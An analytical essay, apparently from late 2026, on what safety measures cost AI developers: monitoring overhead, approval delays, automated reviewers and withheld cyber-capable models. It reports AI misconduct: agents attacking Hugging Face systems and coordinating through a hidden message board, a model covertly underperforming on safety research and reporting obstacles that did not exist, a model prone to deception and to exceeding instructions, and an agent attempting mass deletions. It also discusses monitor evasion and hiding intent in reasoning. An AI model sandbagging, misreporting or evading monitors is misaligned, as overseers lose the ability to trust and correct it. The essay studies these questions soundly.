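Neither company gives a total, and their figures can't be added together because the 20% is ongoing compute use, the two weeks are a delay, and the 150 engineers are a temporary loss of staff. OpenAI's "great cost" includes moving existing work into new environments. That should mostly end, but the company doesn't separate it from what it takes to run those environments afterwards, and a forecast would need the two separated. Neither company's August account includes a measurement of how much less its agents can do under the new rules.

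Some of the new requirements are clearly meant to last. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a service that can stop research jobs across the company. Every research job that involves agents must have an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that if Control Room itself fails, research jobs can't get any output from a model. If a service like this worked 99.9% of the time, its failures would interrupt research for only about nine hours a year. The safety cases could easily take more time, because people have to prepare and approve them.

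OpenAI has published one figure for staff effort. *Research acceleration* reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, with faster growth after the company's response to the July incident. No other major research area had a larger absolute increase. The development tax at OpenAI therefore rose, but a percentage increase doesn't show how large it was to begin with. Some of the work may also have improved the company's products.

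### Heavier safeguards for a better-behaved model

OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is more relevant to the optimists' forecast than any of these figures. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", and the company's tests mostly support this.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot tests in which the model tried to attack surrounding systems | 56% | None |
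| Forbidden hacking requests refused in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| OpenAI's rating of the model's hacking ability | High | Critical |
| Internal tool use that OpenAI required its staff to monitor in August | Training and evaluations | All use |

OpenAI tested Astra with honeypots, which are tempting targets that researchers set up to see whether a model will misbehave. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and ran them in a simulated environment where Astra could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Safeguards observed the model but did not intervene. Astra never attacked those systems, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

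Yet Astra got the heavier safeguards, because OpenAI's rules depend mainly on what a model is able to do. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The definition doesn't consider how likely the model is to do this on its own initiative. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. It therefore paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls and monitored every use of Astra as an agent.

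The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed the same pattern. It behaved about as well as its predecessor in most alignment tests, but OpenAI gave it "our strongest safeguards yet". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter thezvi, quotes these findings from OpenAI's system card. Astra was the first model that OpenAI released with a High rating for the ability to improve AI systems. It was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests, so greater capability may not be the only reason for the stronger safeguards.

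Poor alignment has caused some of OpenAI's delays. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted in an August post on thezvi, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him the company was slowing training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. An OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi said the decision came "at expense to internal acceleration". A better-aligned model would presumably have avoided that slowdown.

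A simple calculation shows how alignment and capability interact. Let p be the chance that a model attempts something seriously harmful during a task, H the harm if the attempt succeeds, and d the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. The expected harm per task is

p × H × (1 − d).

If a new model can do ten times as much harm but tries to do harm a tenth as often, expected harm stays the same with the same safeguards. In principle, better alignment could therefore keep safety costs flat while capability rises, as the optimists expect.

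In practice, developers can't measure p well enough. If a model makes no attempts in n independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Three hundred clean tests are therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, or 10,000 attempts in a million tasks. The honeypots are more tempting than ordinary work, so the rate in normal use is probably far lower. But if a model can break into well-protected systems, even one attempt in a million tasks may be too many, and a few hundred tests can't rule that out. Until developers have better evidence, they have to allow for a higher p by spending more to raise d.

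Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls such tests proxies. Surprisingly, it reports that models that often engaged in "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It also reports that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. Astra's advantage over Sol is therefore probably real, though Astra's true rate of attempts is unlikely to be exactly zero.

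OpenAI later found a problem that the honeypots had not revealed. When Astra worked on safety research, it sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks under two descriptions. Astra met about 16% of the hidden grading criteria for tasks described as capabilities research, but only about 10% for those described as safety research. The monitors had not flagged the problem as misalignment in the sessions where researchers first noticed it. The post quotes Marcus Williams as saying there is no evidence that Astra did this strategically. He thinks it may treat the tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing openly. Whatever the cause, Astra met over a third fewer criteria on the safety version, which is a performance tax on safety research.

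OpenAI responds to the contrast between Astra's behaviour and its safeguards by saying that monitoring can't replace good alignment. It wants future models to be so well aligned that the safeguards are "never triggered". If it succeeded, it would avoid emergency pauses and the work of investigating break-ins and notifying victims. OpenAI has already informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the benefit could be large.

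But OpenAI's probes process every token whether or not the model misbehaves, and most of the work they pass on is probably harmless activity that looks suspicious. If they pass on 5% of tasks and the model attempts something harmful in one task in 10,000, perfect alignment would lower the share passed on to 4.99% at best, so the compute overhead would hardly change. To reduce it much, OpenAI would need monitors that are more precise or use less compute, or enough evidence about p to justify monitoring less.

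Users would also still face false alarms. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security and tasks an agent has been working on for a long time. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and let the agent continue, but if a company is running the agent through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

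## How delay from review grows as AI agents speed up

When a monitor stops an agent by mistake, the user loses time that figures for the monitor's compute don't include. Correct judgements also take time. Unlike a time-to-deployment tax, this delay from review can recur on every task.

The effect of oversight latency depends on whether the agent has to wait for review. With blocking review, an action doesn't run until a person or a monitor approves it, so the work slows down. With later review, the agent keeps working and someone checks afterwards. This doesn't slow the work, but a harmful action can do damage, and more can follow, before the check happens. In both cases, the same latency matters more for a faster agent because it could have done more in that time.

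### The cost of waiting for approval

Suppose an agent takes time t per action, a share p of its actions must wait for approval, and each wait lasts d. A job of n actions takes n × t without review, and review adds n × p × d. Dividing the total by n × t gives

slowdown = 1 + p × d / t.

If 1% of an agent's actions each wait 30 minutes for review, a job of 1,000 actions includes 300 minutes of waiting. An agent that takes one minute per action finishes the job in 1,300 minutes, 1.3 times as long as it would need without review. An agent that takes six seconds per action finishes in 400 minutes, four times as long as it would need without review. The second agent acts ten times as fast but finishes the job only about three times as fast, while a rival that skips review gets the whole tenfold gain. With review, no further gain in speed could bring the job below 300 minutes.

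Parallel work reduces the effect of these delays, because a user can run other agents while one waits for review. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and that more of its researchers were running several agents at once. With enough independent tasks, the waits might reduce total output only slightly, but they still delay any project whose next step depends on the action under review.

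Running more agents also gives reviewers more to read. If the six-second agent switches to another task whenever it has to wait, it sends reviewers six actions an hour. At five minutes per review, one person can keep up with at most two such agents, compared with 20 agents that take a minute per action. The queue lengthens well before that limit. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average time to a decision is the average length of a review divided by the share of the reviewer's time that is free. If reviews average five minutes, a decision takes an average of 10 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time and 50 minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time.

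The delay from review doesn't show up with a chat assistant, because the user reads each answer anyway and the assistant can't continue until the user sends another message. A bad answer also usually does little harm until someone acts on it. Much agent use is still similar. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), half of all turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, last less than about 45 seconds before the agent stops. But the longest turns grew between October 2025 and January 2026, when the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. An average over all use would be a poor estimate of how much delay review adds to those long jobs.

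### What an agent can do in 30 minutes

OpenAI's August monitoring system mostly checks agents while they work. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity.

In the example above, the slower agent takes 30 actions before an alert arrives at 30 minutes, and the faster one takes 300. If staff then use their full half hour, the totals are 60 and 600. Real alerts may arrive much sooner, but the 30-minute target doesn't count any time before the system surfaces the problem.

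The target still improves on OpenAI's earlier monitor for internal coding agents, which, according to IT Brief UK, reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. An agent that misbehaved at the start of a four-hour task could therefore have continued until the end, and the review might have come half an hour later. OpenAI said that lower latency could eventually allow checks before actions run.

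Exposure matters less when people can undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude classified the actions, often without seeing the customer's whole system. A developer could hold only the irreversible actions for approval and review the rest later. But if each held action waited 30 minutes, an agent that takes six seconds per action would still take 3.4 times as long overall.

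Some mistakes are bad enough to justify delaying an agent for review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. An alert half an hour later would probably have been too late to save the jobs.

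Quick alerts also don't help if nobody understands what they mean. OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face incident begins on 12 May, when an agent left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, one team saw an agent using what had become an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to the incident on 5 July, more than seven weeks after the first note, did not know that the board existed. Cutting the time to an alert from 30 minutes to ten would have made little difference to that delay.

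### When human reviewers can't keep up

The best evidence on how people cope with faster work comes from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it takes effect.

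| Measure | Before the AI ramp-up | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Time within which 90% of pull requests with a commented human review were finished | about 63 hours | about 73 hours |

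Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell by almost half, but the number with one rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21/39), roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and they checked the extra work more lightly or not at all.

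The company therefore reduced p in the formula rather than d. The time taken by reviews with comments peaked at about 114 hours in 2025 and never returned to its earlier level. Delays across all pull requests fell again in 2026 because fewer of them went through such reviews.

Lighter review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and He and colleagues found no evidence that AI-written changes were more likely to need a follow-up fix. They caution that these measures miss many defects and provide little information about long-term maintenance. For a company selling software, lighter review may have been a sensible choice. It would be harder to defend if the reviewers were looking for rare sabotage, which could have almost no effect on the number of reversed changes.

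The study covers one company with an unusually strong commitment to AI and no limit on spending for its tools. After the first human review, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, but they may have been harder in ways the data don't show. Other research also suggests that AI-generated code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, so the extra effort may take different forms in different places.

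A similar pattern appears in public AI research software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that another person reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of changes from developers running fleets of agents. The same developers' review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI does not explain the whole gap. A smaller gap in review rates between AI-written and other changes disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor.

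Some companies now treat human review as the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others in the debate want people to remain accountable at every step.

People at OpenAI also have to attend to long tasks because agents often still need help. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure doesn't measure safety review, because researchers were steering the agents, but it does mean someone was already looking at the work, much as a chat user reads an answer. If agents stop needing help, that incidental check will disappear, and a developer that wants a person to look at the work will have to pay for that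 separately.

### What approval prompts achieve

Coding agents offer a direct test of blocking review. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. The prompts also cause what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which users click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

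Many users turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to still oversee the agent, but by reviewing its actions later instead of approving each one before it runs.

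Users who keep approval prompts on approve 97% of them. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

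The experiment probably makes people look like worse reviewers than they are, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. Even so, the gap is very large. If a tired user approves nearly everything, the developer accepts the delay without getting much safety in return.

Anthropic made automated approval the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI had released in April. An agent can act freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent judges any request to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 would have needed a person's approval under the old system. The automated reviewer approved 713 of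 these and rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative to four of the rejected actions and had to stop and ask the user about the other three.

The share of actions that wait for a person therefore fell from 7.2% to 0.03%. For the agent that takes six seconds per action, with 30-minute waits, this reduces the slowdown from a factor of 22.6 to 1.09. The 22.6 figure applies to a user who leaves the agent running and checks in every half hour or so, since a user at the keyboard would approve most requests much faster. The coding-tool company Cursor reports a comparable result. Its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in its automated mode involve at least one interruption.

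Even rare stops can be a problem on long tasks. If each action has an independent 0.03% chance of causing a stop, the chance of finishing without one is 74% for a task of 1,000 actions and 5% for a task of 10,000. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra is a separate system and may have a very different rate. But a false alarm from it ends the task outright in OpenAI's API, so a customer who can't resume from a saved point may lose hours of work, not just the time a review takes.

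### Automated reviewers that speed up with the agents

If automated reviewers get faster at the same rate as agents, d / t stays constant, and so does the slowdown. This is the main reason to think delay will remain manageable. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, which is consistent with this reasoning.

Checking code may also take less work than writing it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's code reviewer could catch a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. A reviewer may need to find only one fault to reject a change, while writing a correct change can require a broad search.

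Automated reviewers still refer some cases to people, who don't get faster. Let a be the time an automated check takes, r the share of checks that end with a person, and h the wait for that person. The slowdown becomes

1 + p × (a + r × h) / t.

In OpenAI's snapshot, p is 7.2% and r is 3/720, or about 0.4%. If an action and an automated check each take six seconds and a person takes 30 minutes, the slowdown is a factor of about 1.16. If the agent and the automated reviewer both become ten times faster, it rises to about 1.97, almost entirely because of the three actions in 10,000 that go to a person. To keep it at 1.16, the developer would have to send people a tenth as many cases, which means letting the automated reviewer decide more of the doubtful ones.

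Automated reviewers still miss some harmful actions. OpenAI's reviewer rejected 99.3% of test cases in three categories of attack that used planted instructions to hijack the agent, but only 90.3% of cases in which the agent went too far on its own. Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after improvements. These rates compare well with those of an inattentive user. But if the share of its actions that are harmful stays the same, an agent that works ten times faster will get ten times as many harmful actions past the reviewer in an hour.

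The other assumption is that the reviewer and the agent fail in different ways. If an agent attempts something harmful once in 10,000 actions and a reviewer independently misses a tenth of those attempts, one action in 100,000 is harmful and gets through. If the same flaw leads the agent to make the attempt and the reviewer to approve it, the rate could be as high as one in 10,000.

This is a practical concern because OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure whether the model learns to get around its own checks. As a rough substitute, they measured how often the reviewer's comments led to code changes, and found a rate of 46% for code the model had written alone and 53% for human-written code. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, which seems fair. But its performance fell faster on model-written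 code when they gave it less compute for thinking. A developer that shortens reviews to keep pace with its agents might therefore lose more accuracy on the agents' code than on human-written code.

None of these tests shows that an automated reviewer could catch a scheming agent. Trębacz and colleagues say their April system shouldn't be relied on for this, since such an agent could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. They recommend other safeguards as well, including monitoring the chain of thought. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that a model might also hide its intentions in its chain of thought, but says the company designed its training to make this less likely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

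Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Those changes will have to wait for a person even if every other check is automatic.

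## Models and capabilities that developers held back

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose not to sell some capabilities of their strongest models. Most of the restrictions applied to cybersecurity work, because the skill that lets a defender find and repair a software flaw also lets an attacker exploit it.

| Model | What most customers could not use | Who still had access | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
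| Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model | Selected organisations | From April; a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, came out on 9 June |
| Claude Fable 5 | Advanced security work | Selected partners, through Mythos 5 | From 9 June |
| Claude Fable 5 | The whole model | No customers | 12 June to 1 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Advanced security work | A few testers, with vetted defenders to follow | From 3 September; its successor of 17 November also has extra filters |
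| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | No customers | Cancelled in late September; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April. The public first got a model of that class about two months later, when Anthropic released two versions of one model. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has classifiers that block requests related to hacking.

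The classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which a defender might request for good reasons. Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests to make it less likely that a harmful one gets through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number working on the safeguards.

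Anthropic knew the false alarms would frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Most people were clearly better off than in April, when an accountant, for example, had no access to Mythos Preview even though nobody was worried about its use for spreadsheets. With Fable 5, most of the loss fell on people who work on software security.

The US government, not Anthropic, was responsible for the 18-day suspension in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from both models. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute, lost access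 at 9:59pm.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 (which anyone can download), could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the finding was minor, but outsiders with the report could check its claim.

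The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's account is right, this inconveniences users for very little added safety, since an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The 18 days are therefore only weak evidence about what a careful developer has to give up, though they are better evidence that what a developer loses by releasing a very capable model depends partly on how governments react to imperfect safeguards.

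### GPT-6 Astra and security work

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT users and software developers. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work, and promised access later through Daybreak Blue, one tier of a programme for vetted security specialists.

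According to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, the public version refuses, for example, to write a working exploit that proves a vulnerability is real. Defenders use these exploits to decide which of many reported flaws need urgent repair. Daybreak is meant to let vetted specialists write such exploits, analyse malicious software and develop ways to detect attacks.

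OpenAI said before the launch that it expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and a security researcher whose ordinary work looks suspicious could easily end up in that group.

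Later results give some idea of what defenders were missing. On 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised penetration testing and exploit development. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that the browser's developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model also helped produce working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown.

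Both sides of the argument about access can cite these numbers. An attacker with the same model could have used the 588 unknown flaws before anyone fixed them. But the flaws existed whether or not OpenAI restricted its models, and each week without access left defenders less time to find them before attackers did.

OpenAI can reduce the loss by looking for flaws itself. It has sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Firefox and Linux are prominent projects that a developer would naturally check first. A hospital that wants to test its own scheduling software is less likely to get that help, so restrictions probably harm small and obscure organisations the most.

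The restrictions have only partly loosened. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, has extra filters for some security requests, and OpenAI says it is working to expand Daybreak, according to Realitatea's Romanian news report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). According to system card passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI also adjusted which high-risk requests the new models refuse after finding that these models resisted jailbreaks less well. Training that makes a model less robust can therefore reduce the capabilities available to customers.

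### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had done badly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

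Customers never got this model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a delay of two and a half to seven weeks, depending on the planned date. Even that may overstate the delay, because GPT-6.2 might have come out in November anyway. In that case, customers lost a few weeks' use of an intermediate version.

The model OpenAI scrapped before unveiling Astra may have had little commercial value. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in reporting its work to users. Customers want both, so, as the optimists would expect, OpenAI might have had commercial reasons to hold the model back even if it cared nothing about catastrophe.

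OpenAI also kept selling other models. It released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day after news of the cancellation broke, and advertised it as having nearly Astra's intelligence for coding and professional work at a fifth of the price. GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for operating computers, followed on 26 October. A developer with several products can hold one back much more easily than a company whose income depends on a single model.

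Jackson thinks the cancellation was probably right but that a private company shouldn't make that decision. A less careful company could have released the same model. Fable 5's suspension shows the difficulty with leaving the decision to a government that acts within days on limited evidence. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The losses from caution would then depend on how good that process is, as well as on the models.

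### Why refusal rates on ordinary chat miss this cost

OpenAI restricted Astra's security work, but the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra generally refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and responded more safely to harmful ones. Someone who measured the alignment tax by counting refusals in everyday conversations would conclude that the tax had fallen.

As with Anthropic's weapons classifiers, the average doesn't show where the losses fall. Suppose 0.5% of requests ask for advanced security work and the developer blocks 80% of them. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. But suppose each of these requests is worth 50 times as much to the customer as the average other request. They then account for about 20% of the model's total value, and blocking 80% of them removes about 16% of that value. The factor of 50 is invented, but finding a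 vulnerability before an attacker does can easily be worth more than rewriting 50 emails.

Users also lose little from a restriction until the model is good at the restricted work. Fable 5's blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so the user loses the difference between the two models' answers. There may be no difference on a simple debugging task, but on a task that only Fable 5 can do, the user loses the whole result. Security teams would have lost almost nothing from the same restriction on a 2022 chat assistant, because it could not find serious vulnerabilities in a hardened browser.

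Capability benchmarks can also miss the loss. OpenAI published results showing that Astra was far better than Sol at turning vulnerabilities into working exploits, and noted that the scores came from Daybreak Blue access rather than the standard version. A reader who compared such scores across models would see a large gain in capability and no tax, while an ordinary customer who asked for the same work would get a refusal. To measure this part of the tax, researchers would have to test the standard version on tasks from the restricted fields.

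### What Anthropic's revenue shows

Anthropic's reported revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from over $30 billion in April to over $65 billion by the end of July. During those months, the company withheld Mythos Preview, restricted Fable 5 and lost Fable 5 altogether for 18 days. If holding back models were very expensive, revenue is one of the first places we would expect to see the loss.

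The company's filing for its stock market listing gives firmer figures, though it leaves the run rate blank. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.56 billion in the second quarter. The first quarter therefore brought in about $4.73 billion, and revenue grew by about 145% in the second. Fable 5 was on sale for less than four days of that second quarter, so Anthropic evidently didn't need to sell its most capable model to everyone to grow.

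This result can help a company decide whether it can afford to wait, but it doesn't show that waiting cost Anthropic nothing. The cost is the difference between what Anthropic earned and what it would have earned without the restrictions, and nobody observed the second figure. If its run rate would otherwise have reached $75 billion by the end of July, the restrictions reduced it by $10 billion, but the published figures would be the same.

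The penalty may have been small at the time, because demand for AI models was growing quickly and a company short of computing power can sell what it has to users of an older model instead. Anthropic seems to have rationed Fable 5. When the model returned in July, subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to end that access on 7 July and charge for the model separately, then postponed the change to 12 July after complaints. If capacity was the limit, selling the model sooner would have brought in less extra revenue than its popularity suggests. The pricing change also makes it harder to separate the effect of safeguards from that of ordinary business decisions.

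The third quarter was weaker. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter. Three months at the press-reported run rate for the end of July would have produced about $16.25 billion, so if that rate was accurate, growth must have slowed sharply after July.

One of the causes that thezvi names is a safeguard, Anthropic's policy of keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic said in June that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Businesses that handle confidential records may be unable to accept it, however good the model is. This is the most direct evidence that a safeguard cost Anthropic sales. Tests of the model's refusals or ability would not detect such a loss, because it comes from a rule about data.

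The size of the effect is still unknown. The same post lists other causes: customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's other models, the strength of Astra (which was on sale for only the last four weeks of the quarter) and possibly the season. Large accounts add to the uncertainty. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, so a change of plans by one of them could outweigh a safeguard's effect on thousands of smaller customers.

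Forecasts made around the June suspension suggest that it mainly added risk. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated Anthropic's valuation 90 days ahead. After the government lifted the order, the pessimistic estimate recovered from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while the median stayed near $1.1 trillion. These estimates come from a model of Anthropic's finances, not from share trading. A longer suspension might also have lost Anthropic foreign customers. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that they would switch to AI models from their own countries, and those who do may not return once access is restored.

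### Restricting customers and restricting researchers

A developer that withholds a model from the public loses revenue and user feedback, but it can still use the model itself. Its engineers can write code, run experiments and build the next model with it, so research can continue at full speed. The developer may even gain an advantage over competitors, whose staff have to work with models that are on sale.

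Restrictions on internal use, such as OpenAI's August pause on some Astra work, affect the research itself. The company later required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model leaves sandboxed research and employees use it for practical work, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI says its requirements slow releases. A delay at the first review can hold back the company's own projects, while a delay at the second mainly affects its customers.

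A simple model shows how the costs differ. Suppose a new AI model would make a company's research s times as fast as the old one does, and the company delays internal use by m months. In those m months, it completes work that would have taken m/s months with the new model, so it falls behind by

m × (1 − 1/s).

If the new model speeds up research by 20% and the company waits two months to use it, the company loses about ten days of research time. If the model doubles the speed of research, the company loses a full month over the same wait. By this formula, the company loses no research time if it keeps the model from customers for two months while staff use it, though a long enough loss of revenue would eventually reduce what it can spend on research.

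As models become more useful for AI research, s rises, and a developer loses more with each month of internal caution. Anthropic seems to expect this. In thezvi's reading of its stock market filing, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. If so, figures on lost sales will become less and less useful for judging the restrictions that matter most to the developer.

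The order on Fable 5 applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as to customers, so while it was in force, part of Anthropic's staff could not legally use the company's best models.

### How long rivals need to catch up

Withholding a capability matters less once people can get it elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. By that estimate, anyone should have been able to download a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview by some point between August and November 2026, and one as good as Astra should follow between January and April 2027. Past gaps are only a rough guide, because a single release can change a developer's lead.

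The suspension of Fable 5 and the delay after GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation were both much shorter than four months. The limits on Astra's security work had lasted about two and a half months when GPT-6.2 came out. A restriction that long can give defenders a head start if enough of them have access during it. If it continues after open models have caught up, attackers can use those models freely while law-abiding customers still face refusals from the better, restricted model.

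Closed competitors can move faster. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, OpenAI had a model that it rated Critical. Thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best product on sale in late October because of its newer Claude Opus 5.5, while OpenAI's customers were waiting for GPT-6.2. A delay of a few weeks can therefore let a rival lead the market, though Opus 5.5 might also have been better than GPT-6.1 Astra.

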